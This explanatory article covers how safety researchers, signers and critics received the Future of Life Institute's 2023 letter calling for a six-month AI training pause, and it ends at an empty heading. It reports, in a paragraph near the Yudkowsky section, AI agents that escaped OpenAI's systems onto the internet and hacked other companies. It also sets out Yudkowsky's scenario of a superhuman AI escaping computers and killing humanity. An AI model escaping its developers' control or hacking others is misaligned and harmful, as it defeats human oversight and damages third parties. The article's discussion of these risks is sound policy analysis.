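# How AI safety researchers and policy professionals received the 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause

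## What the letter asked for and how it was published

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter of about 600 words from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit. Dated 22 March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The laboratories did not stop, and AI safety researchers and policy professionals have argued about the request ever since. Much of that argument depends on the letter's exact wording.

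FLI has worked since 2014 on the dangers of powerful technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its president and co-founder, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told the US Senate that it aims to realize the benefits of such technologies while minimizing the risk of catastrophic harm. Much of its AI work concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* named the Musk Foundation as a major donor. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. According to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits.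 Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

### GPT-4, training runs and compute

OpenAI announced GPT-4, then the newest language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, two weeks before the letter became public. The magazine Wired noted in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that GPT-4 scored highly on many academic tests but still made trivial mistakes in logic.

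A training run is the computation that produces such a model. Developers pass a very large amount of text through specialized chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. They release the model later, sometimes much later. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Wired that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.) FLI was therefore asking developers to pause a stage of the work that outsiders do not see.

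FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted this on the day the letter made the news and gave the usual answer, that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it. FLI gave a similar answer in its FAQ two days later, writing that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which FLI did not specify.

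*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 12 April, made the fuller case for measuring computation, or "compute". Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips running for months, which only a few organizations could afford. Regulators can also measure compute more easily than talent or ideas, because chips can be counted and a handful of companies control their supply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so FLI relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. He estimated that GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much compute as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, released in 2020. On those figures, every other developer would have been well below a threshold set at GPT-4's compute. FLI conceded that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed for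 a given ability, which means a fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time.

### The text of the letter

FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. It cited twelve works in support, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by researchers who rejected the letter. The phrase "existential risk" appears in the letter only in the titles of cited works.

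FLI then asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of their civilization. The last two questions concerned systems that nobody had yet built, whereas propaganda and job losses were plausible effects of the products of 2023. FLI did not rank the four questions, and people with very different worries could sign. It insisted that "unelected tech leaders" must not settle such matters.

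FLI concluded from this that developers should build powerful AI only once there is good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that the greater a system's potential effects, the stronger that confidence must be. Unlike the six-month pause, this rule has no end date, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

FLI also quoted a recent OpenAI statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any task). OpenAI had written that "at some point" independent review before training might be important, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute. "We agree," FLI replied. "That point is now." This overstated their agreement, because OpenAI had suggested limiting how fast compute grew, at an unspecified time, while FLI wanted the largest training runs to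 stop immediately.

The request itself has several parts, and later critics attacked nearly all of them:

- The pause should begin immediately and last "at least 6 months". Six months was a minimum, although press reports and many critics treated it as the whole proposal.
- It should be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". FLI did not explain in the letter how anyone would verify it, or list the actors.
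- If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI did not say how long to wait, or which governments it meant.

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and some people who favored slowing down refused to sign because they doubted that anyone could meet it. In a footnote, FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles set a weaker standard. They require that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, which a system can satisfy even if there is still plenty of reasonable doubt about its safety.

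The letter also asked for research to be redirected toward making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and aligned, and it listed measures for governments to speed up at the same time. It closed by promising a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. To show that society can halt a dangerous technology, it cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics.

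FLI wrote that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and added in the FAQ that systems already on the market could stay there. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4, and smaller developers could keep training smaller models. FLI described the companies affected as "a very small pool of actors".

### What the FAQ and the policy paper added

FLI published the FAQ on 31 March, after the letter had already drawn loud objections. FLI acknowledged that it might be wrong about how near general AI was, but argued that the stakes justified acting as if it were near. It also affirmed its concern about discrimination, misinformation and the other harms of existing systems. It argued that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up, as some feared. FLI believed that the leading companies would themselves like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, which a public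 commitment by all of them would relieve. It offered no evidence for this beyond the companies' public remarks about risk. Its historical model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

FLI acknowledged that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its main hope for the pause was that companies then racing each other would use the time to coordinate.

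The policy paper turned most of the letter's list of measures into proposals that a legislator could use.

| Measure in the letter | Proposal in *Policymaking in the Pause* |
|---|---|
| New regulatory authorities | National AI agencies with power to set thresholds for oversight, require impact assessments and enforce rules |
| Tracking of capable systems and large pools of compute | A risk assessment before a developer gets access to large amounts of compute; identity checks on the customers of chip suppliers and cloud companies |
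| Auditing and certification | Compulsory outside audits, and a certificate before release, for general-purpose, high-compute or high-stakes systems |
| Watermarking and provenance | Watermarks inside models, to trace leaks; standards for showing where content came from; laws requiring chatbots to disclose what they are |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability (no need to prove negligence) for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems for critical functions |
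| Public funding for safety research | A significant increase, with at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory going to technical safety |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | None |

Most of these proposals would take effect once a model existed. Only the compute proposal bears directly on training, and it is the closest FLI came to explaining how a pause could be "verifiable". Governments would monitor compute use in data centers, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorized runs. Little of this infrastructure existed in March 2023, so an immediate pause would have depended largely on the companies' word.

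FLI also restated the request in the paper, this time as a pause *until* laboratories had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Laboratories might take six months to meet that condition, or might never meet it. FLI granted that six months might not be enough for its recommendations, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still". Within three weeks of the letter's date, FLI had therefore published two requests, one with a minimum length and one with a condition for ending, and supporters and critics did not always have the same one in mind.

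### The release and the false signatures

*Why They're Worried*, an interview study of early signers by Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reports that FLI had gathered hundreds of signatures from researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the public about a week later. Vice gave the day as Tuesday, which was 28 March, while the New York Times, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, gave it as Wednesday. Somebody shared the letter on social media before FLI's embargo ended, which probably explains the difference.

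Wired first quoted a version of the letter that included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to be paused. OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5, and FLI's final version lacks the phrase. If OpenAI's statement was accurate, the pause would have kept the company from starting its next big training run but would not have interrupted any training of GPT-5.

Fake signatures did the letter more damage. Before the embargo lifted, the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared near the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice president, told the journalist Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after publication, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice found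 that impostors had also signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. People who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the list.

A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's and Harari's signatures. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had let names appear before checking them, and it changed this only after the fake signatures made the news. It then stopped displaying new signatures while it worked through the backlog, and posted a notice saying it had directly verified the names near the top. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that the vetting was still going on. FLI's open-letter pages now describe an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review before any name appears.

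### Why the signature counts differ

The freeze on new names also largely explains why published totals range from 1,100 to 50,000. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000. Reuters most likely counted the names on display, while FLI counted the names received. FLI's later figures fit this explanation. It gave "over 20,000" in the April policy paper and 27,565 in a PDF of the letter made on 5 May. The total appears to have dropped by a third and then risen because a backlog of names was being checked.

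In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) again gave the number of signatures as "more than 30,000". The counter on the letter's own page stood at 33,705 in a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but the page itself showed 31,810 later that year.

The figure of 50,000 signatures comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote less than two months after the letter was published and did not give a source. It may count every submission, including fakes and duplicates. FLI's own totals are all far lower, and "more than 30,000" is the safer figure for signatures that FLI accepted.

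## Who signed, who declined and what the signers hoped for

Eight of the fifteen people below signed the letter and seven did not. The seven include Altman and Gates, whose apparent signatures were fake. Many of the signers' roles come from EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, which reprinted the best-known names on FLI's list.

| Person | Role in March 2023 | Signed? | Reason in brief |
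|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | Yes | To alert the public and gain time for regulation |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Yes | Developers cannot say whether their models have goals of their own |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of FLI | Yes | Existential risk |
| Victoria Krakovna | Research scientist at DeepMind, co-founder of FLI | Yes | Not stated with her signature |
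| Nate Soares | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Yes | A step in the right direction, though too small |
| Connor Leahy | Chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety company | Yes | A useful reality check, despite some disagreement |
| Gary Marcus | Professor emeritus at New York University, critic of language models | Yes | Imperfect, but right in spirit |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter | Yes | Long-standing "extreme concerns" about AI, as he later testified |
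| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | No | Six months was far too little |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | The letter lacked technical detail about where to pause |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural network pioneer, then at Google | No | Did not want to criticize companies publicly before leaving Google |
| Steven Byrnes | AI safety researcher | No | A limit on size would push developers toward better algorithms |
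| Scott Aaronson | Computer scientist on leave at OpenAI | No | No clear test for when training could resume |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | No | Asking one group to pause would not solve the problem |
| Andrew Ng | Founder of DeepLearning.AI, an education company | No | Companies would not agree, and a government ban would do harm |

Soares and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute and held nearly the same view of the danger, but only Soares signed. They disagreed about whether to sign a request they both considered much too small. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of early reactions, *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), both thought the letter was a step in the right direction, and Yudkowsky was glad that people were signing. Soares agreed more with the much harsher article that Yudkowsky had just published in Time than with the letter.

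The people who declined had less in common. Ng seemed to think the laboratories' existing safety work was good enough. Byrnes expected very dangerous AI to arrive eventually and wanted it to come later, because he believed the world was badly unprepared for it. He did not oppose slowing down, but he declined to sign because he thought this particular pause would make such AI arrive sooner.

### Staff signed, leaders did not

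Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind did not sign, nor did the head of any other frontier company. But the DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar did. When the list had 1,125 names, the German technology site The Decoder found a developer from Google on it and nobody from OpenAI. The prominent names that EMSNow reprinted include nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

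Wired reported that Microsoft employees had "seemingly" signed as well, but FLI had not yet vetted most names. One engineer at a large technology company confirmed to Wired that he had signed, but asked not to be named because his employer had not authorized him to speak to the press. Such restrictions may help explain why so few employees of the companies concerned appeared under their own names, though many may have disagreed with the letter.

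In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signers. Two of the executives ran AI companies. They were Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. But the institute wanted only a handful of organizations to stop, and neither Conjecture nor Stability AI was among them. Nearly all of the chief executives who signed were therefore asking other organizations to pause, not their own.

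The leaders' absence did not mean that they denied the danger. As Meyer (2023) pointed out, many of the leading players who had sat out the letter signed a one-sentence statement two months later, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Gates all appear among the signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. That statement did not ask them to stop anything. (In July 2026 leaders of frontier companies did sign a letter about slowing down, along with more than 1,200 staff, according to Fortune (2026).)

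### What the early signers expected

Newspapers interviewed the famous signers and mostly ignored the rest. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, tried to correct this in a study they wrote for a course that spring. They emailed the first hundred signers who had public email addresses, then nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because they thought a message from an MIT address would get through. Signers who had no time for a half-hour interview could fill in an online form. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

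Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their method has an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of their emails got a reply. Searching for public addresses favors professors over company engineers, and they skewed the sample further by deliberately looking for MIT people. FLI had also personally approached many of the earliest signers, and people who sign because a respected organization asks them may agree with a text less than strangers who find it on their own. The study is therefore good evidence that people could sign without agreeing, though it is poor evidence of how many of the 30,000 later signers did so.

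Almost none of the signers in the sample had much hope that the laboratories would pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Quite a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the students that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

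Some did want the pause on its merits. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than FLI. He considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to proceed. But most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter.

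They worried instead about effects that were already visible or close. Several mentioned convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, and people's attachment to chatbots. Most brought up jobs. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of the content moderators whom technology companies employ through contractors in poor countries. He also called releasing systems that nobody understood "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (a way of training software through rewards), made a similar point, saying that a civil engineer with a new bridge design does not build it and let the public try it out.

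Signers outside the study said much the same. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Wired that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers, but wanted people to gain some experience of how GPT-4 could be used and misused before anyone raced to build its successor. Even Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the text, had reservations about its longer-range fears. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), he wrote that the likely danger was that people would use these tools and their successors with bad intentions or without understanding the consequences. He thought it important to study the longer-term risk of systems that harm people despite their programmers' aims, but disagreed with much of what "long-termists" had written about it. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but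 had changed his mind because progress had been unexpectedly fast.

Bengio called the hope of persuading the companies "slim". At FLI's press conference, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he also said that six months would not be enough for society to find solutions, "but we have to start somewhere". Six months later Max Tegmark, who had organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies either. Interviews from April and May 2023 support his claim, which he had an obvious reason to make once the companies had ignored him. Signers were already saying the same thing before the six months were over.

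### The three audiences

Struckman and Kupiec found that the letter's signers were trying to reach developers, regulators and the public.

Signers who had developers in mind mostly did not see them as villains. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust one another to slow down. Reiner thought the letter could help with this because it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". An executive who wanted to delay a release could point to a thousand experts who thought delay sensible. Reiner believed the companies had slowed down a little, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli did not believe it at all. He said someone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would hardly let a group of researchers and ethicists get in the way.

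Other signers had given up on the companies and meant the letter for governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," Winfield said. "Regulators will." Marc Rotenberg, who signed as president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was already preparing a complaint that asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and block upgrades to ChatGPT until it had adequate safeguards. Phillip Isola of MIT had a lower opinion of regulators but was encouraged that the Biden administration was moving quickly. "They'll probably mess it up," he said, "but it's better than ignoring it."

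The letter's third audience was the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". Koppel would have done a lot to convince one more person to take the risks seriously. Kwon and Koppel disagreed about which AI problems were most pressing, but both could want the same news coverage.

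It was hard to serve all three audiences with one text. A dramatic demand that no company would accept could still attract wide newspaper coverage and get legislators' attention. It was less useful to a cautious executive, whose colleagues could dismiss the whole letter as unrealistic. FLI chose the dramatic demand, which best suited the signers who cared most about publicity.

### The case for signing a letter one partly disagrees with

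Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, gave one of the fullest defenses of the letter by someone who disliked much of it. He thought FLI had mixed up job losses and propaganda with the possible end of humanity, which needs a different response. He also thought the letter's rule that developers must first be confident of positive effects came close to an undeclared ban. He expected little from the pause itself, because OpenAI and Google could use the six months to collect data, refine their existing models and build products on them. A GPT-5 that started training six months late would also benefit from almost six months of better methods.

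Mowshowitz was still "net happy" with the letter, mainly because a pause would be practice at coordinating. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want AI developers to coordinate later should get them to coordinate now, even if it seems too early, because once it no longer seems too early it will be too late. Mowshowitz argued that the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody believes the others will take part. By his count, at most four organizations could train something more powerful than GPT-4 in the following six months. Large training runs were also easier to control than anything a company or hobbyist might later do with a finished model. If those four organizations promised to pause and did so, each would have some reason to believe the others' next promise, when more might depend on it.

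Mowshowitz compared the pause to a safety test that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had run on GPT-4 before its release. The testers looked for signs that the model might pose an existential threat. He thought the test offered almost no protection, because OpenAI kept improving the model afterward and soon connected it to outside software. But he considered it practice for tests that might one day matter, and he saw the pause the same way.

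This argument has an obvious weakness. Companies practice coordination only if they coordinate, and Mowshowitz himself saw little chance that they would. His two main points are also in tension. He argued that the pause would require very little sacrifice from the companies, but if so, a company that kept its promise would have given its rivals only weak evidence that it would keep a more demanding one. Such a pause would fall well short of building trust, but it could leave the companies with working contacts, some method of checking on one another, and a precedent that lawyers and boards had already accepted, all of which would be useful for later coordination.

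Practising a pause could also backfire. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author wanted to slow AI development immediately but was unsure about the letter, suggested that if the laboratories paused for six months and then went straight back to work, people might conclude that pausing was an empty performance. Rivals might also use the time to catch up with OpenAI, which might then plan an even larger training run to get ahead again. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that a call for a pause in 2023 would be a false alarm, and that people would pay less attention to a later one. One reader of the essay asked whether practice was a good enough reason to pursue a bad policy. Mowshowitz would presumably answer that the policy was harmless at worst. That depends on whether six months could change who was ahead, which he and the letter's critics disagreed about.

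The other two reasons for signing do not depend on a pause happening. A company can use the letter as cover whether or not its rivals stop, and a thousand experts can put their concern on record even if every laboratory ignores them. Almost nobody in the study expected a pause, so these reasons fit what the signers said better than the argument from practice does. Mowshowitz told people who wanted a better text that nobody waits to call for a ceasefire until both sides have agreed on the trade terms that will follow it. He wrote that people who sign only when every later step is settled will never manage to act together. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, was more modest, telling the MIT students that you do not agree with everything in such a document but "weigh it up."

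Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, is the signer hardest to reconcile with this view. He told Struckman that he "disagreed with almost every line", but he signed. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. FLI had not quite written that, and came nearest to it in the remark about "unelected tech leaders". Vardi also rejected the letter's sense of impending doom because he thought the "clear and present danger" needed attention first.

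Vardi's signature is good evidence that he was concerned. He was worried enough to suggest that governments might regulate advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, and he agreed with FLI on the direction even though he disliked nearly all of its reasons. His name is less useful to a company that wants cover for being cautious, because a board member who looked him up would find an expert who wanted regulation but thought little of the document he had signed. His signature is very weak evidence of support for the letter's specific request, a six-month stop to large training runs, yet reporters and politicians who cited "more than 1,000 experts" were counting him as a supporter of it.

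A signer who disliked the letter's wording could easily explain that later, but one who thought its central demand was impossible would find it harder to explain signing. If the companies had paused, written their protocols and announced that their systems were now safe beyond a reasonable doubt, a signer who believed that no protocol could achieve this would have had to say so. The companies could fairly have asked why he had requested one. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, signed and then asked FLI to remove his name a day later, as scientists began to argue about what the best demands would be.

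FLI acknowledged in the FAQ that not all signers agreed with it "a hundred percent" and said that was fine. But the list gave only names and job titles, so readers could not tell from it how Koppel, who thought the letter too mild, differed from Vardi.

### The charge of self-interest

Many people suspected that some signers wanted the pause to catch up with OpenAI, and Musk gave them good reason to. He had helped found and fund OpenAI, had fallen out with its leaders, and in 2023 set up a competitor, xAI, which he did not mention when he signed.

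Musk was asked about the letter under oath three years later, when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him why he had not disclosed xAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" which hundreds of other people had also signed. The Verge reported that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but newspapers had reported in April 2023 that Nevada's records dated the incorporation to 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. On either account, he was planning to compete with OpenAI when he signed.

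Savitt used this to suggest a pattern. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes hours of questioning that implied Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. Savitt was arguing for OpenAI's side, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had noticed something similar. She told the lawyers, outside the jury's hearing, that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

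The letter's terms favored newcomers, since a company with no model was far from reaching the limit. OpenAI may have been the only company that could have exceeded it within six months. FLI and Mowshowitz both replied that nobody could catch up in that time, and they were probably right about a company that had barely begun to hire. Still, a new competitor loses nothing from a pause that restricts only the leader, and it might gain a little.

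Musk's signature is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because he had a reason to sign whether or not the danger was real. He may still have been sincere. His gift to FLI came eight years before he founded xAI, and he may have been both frightened of AI and eager to build it, as Altman and Amodei were. His motive also doesn't explain the letter's text, which FLI's staff wrote.

The views of those who declined should also be discounted for self-interest. OpenAI stood to lose more from the pause than anyone, so Altman's objections to the letter should be judged on their merits, as should Musk's support for it. FLI's circle had an interest too, since people tend to sign their own organization's letters. Five of the 28 names that EMSNow reprinted were FLI co-founders, directors or officers, including Krakovna. Her DeepMind colleagues Kenton and Kumar are better evidence of disinterested support,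 because they publicly asked for a pause that would have applied to their own employer. The professors in the MIT study are also better evidence, because most of them had no company to protect.

Those professors nevertheless relied on Musk's fame to get the letter noticed. Baeza-Yates thought the request was mistaken but signed because, with such prominent names at the top, the letter "had a potential for public impact". That prominence also meant that most of the coverage focused on Musk and Tegmark, and Struckman and Kupiec complained that hardly anyone had asked the other signers what they thought.

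## The view that six months was far too little

On 29 March 2023, the day the letter made the news, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky explaining why he had not signed it. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it".

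### Why Yudkowsky thought safety could take decades

FLI had warned about AI with "human-competitive" intelligence. Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people. He thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance which abilities will appear or when.

Yudkowsky argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life in general. An AI without that concern would use the matter around it, including human bodies, for whatever it was trying to achieve, even if it hated no one. People would lose any conflict with it, much as an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one. It would not stay confined to computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email. He therefore expected that a superhuman AI built under anything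 like the conditions of 2023 would kill everyone on Earth. He accepted that people could in principle build something much smarter than themselves and survive, but only with careful preparation and new scientific insights. He thought OpenAI's stated plan, to have a future AI work out alignment, should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

Yudkowsky's figure of decades comes from a rough comparison. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill everyone. The comparison is weak evidence, because the time it took to build AI is a poor guide to the time needed to control it, and he did not break down the remaining work. But his case against the letter does not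 depend on the work taking thirty years, since a six-month pause would cover only a tenth of it even if it took five.

Yudkowsky's claim that developers get only one try matters more. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If he is right, developers have to work out how to prevent that failure before they build the system, and a pause must last until they have done so. But if weaker systems fail first in similar ways, and people survive, developers can learn from those failures, and a short pause to write better rules could be very useful.

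Smaller failures have since occurred. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got out of OpenAI's systems onto the internet in 2026 and hacked other companies. People survived and investigated, so developers do get some warnings. But they may not learn enough from them, and a superhuman system might not fail as visibly.

Another reason Yudkowsky's essay gave for stopping was that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. He thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating the talk of self-awareness in its training data. After another jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he believed, nobody could justifiably say even that. This worried him partly because the AI might deserve rights, and partly because he took it as a sign that developers did not understand what they were making.

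### What he asked for instead

FLI had appealed first to the laboratories and then to governments. Yudkowsky had little hope that the laboratories would act, and wanted the rest of humanity to step in. He wrote that many AI researchers expected a catastrophe, and said so more often in private than in public, but kept working because they believed others would continue without them.

| | The letter | Yudkowsky's essay |
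|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Where | All AI laboratories | Worldwide, including governments and militaries |
| Limit on training | Nothing more powerful than GPT-4 | A ceiling on compute, lowered over the years |
| Existing computing clusters | No change | Shut down the large ones |
| Tracking | Oversight of large pools of compute | Tracking of every graphics processor (the chip used for training) sold |
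| If someone refuses | A government moratorium | Destruction of the data center, by airstrike if necessary |

Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on computing power for AI training to fall over time to make up for better algorithms. FLI soon conceded too that better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit. Yudkowsky said he might exempt AI trained only on biology problems and not on text from the internet, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the matter. He wrote that if the policy began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

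Some critics accused him of calling for violence, and others said he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign an agreement. In notes on 30 and 31 March, he replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about what his proposal would require so that people could argue it was too much. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that allied countries should be willing to destroy a dangerous data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He wanted them to announce this well in advance because he blamed both world wars on countries being unclear about what would make them fight.

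Yudkowsky conceded that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it had never joined would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The precedent is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of this. "I expect that we all die," he wrote. Many of the letter's signers also thought the pause they requested was unlikely, but they hoped that requesting it would lead to publicity or regulation. Yudkowsky made his proposal because he believed that nothing smaller would be enough.

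### Why Soares signed

Nate Soares agreed with him about nearly all of this but signed the letter as a step in the right direction. Soares wanted the leading laboratories to stop work on more capable systems until somebody had a plan that would probably succeed. He also thought any one of them could do some good by stopping, even if its rivals continued. On that view, a short or partial pause still has some value.

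Yudkowsky did not deny this, having called the moratorium "an improvement on the margin". They disagreed about the message that a signature would send. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause human extinction, they often answered that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. He wrote that such people deserved to know how bad things were "and not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". FLI had not told them that, but someone who saw only a headline could easily have thought it had.

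He also had a tactical reason. He believed governments would accept a demand as large as his only if policymakers understood that their own children would otherwise die. A modest request does not help them understand this, and may even suggest that the experts think the danger is small.

Soares could answer that people can sign a small request and still make a larger one, as he did by also endorsing Yudkowsky's essay. The letter did not rule out a longer halt, and it helped Yudkowsky's demand somewhat by prompting his essay.

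Both choices were reasonable, partly because the two men were in different positions. Yudkowsky could explain his refusal in a national magazine. Most people who decline to sign a petition have no such platform, so their absence looks like indifference. They can usually make their views heard better by signing and then saying publicly that the request is too small, as Soares did. The case for refusing is stronger when the public is likely to take the request as everything experts think the problem requires. That was a real danger with this letter because FLI's list did not show the signers' reservations.

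Mowshowitz defended six months as a workable compromise, writing that six weeks would be too short to accomplish anything and that nobody could plausibly get agreement to six years. He had not signed the letter, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, from October 2025, he called it "deeply flawed" and said that being happy about it had been "a mistake". He is only one sympathizer, but his change of mind is a reason not to assume that a weak first step does no harm.

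### "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt"

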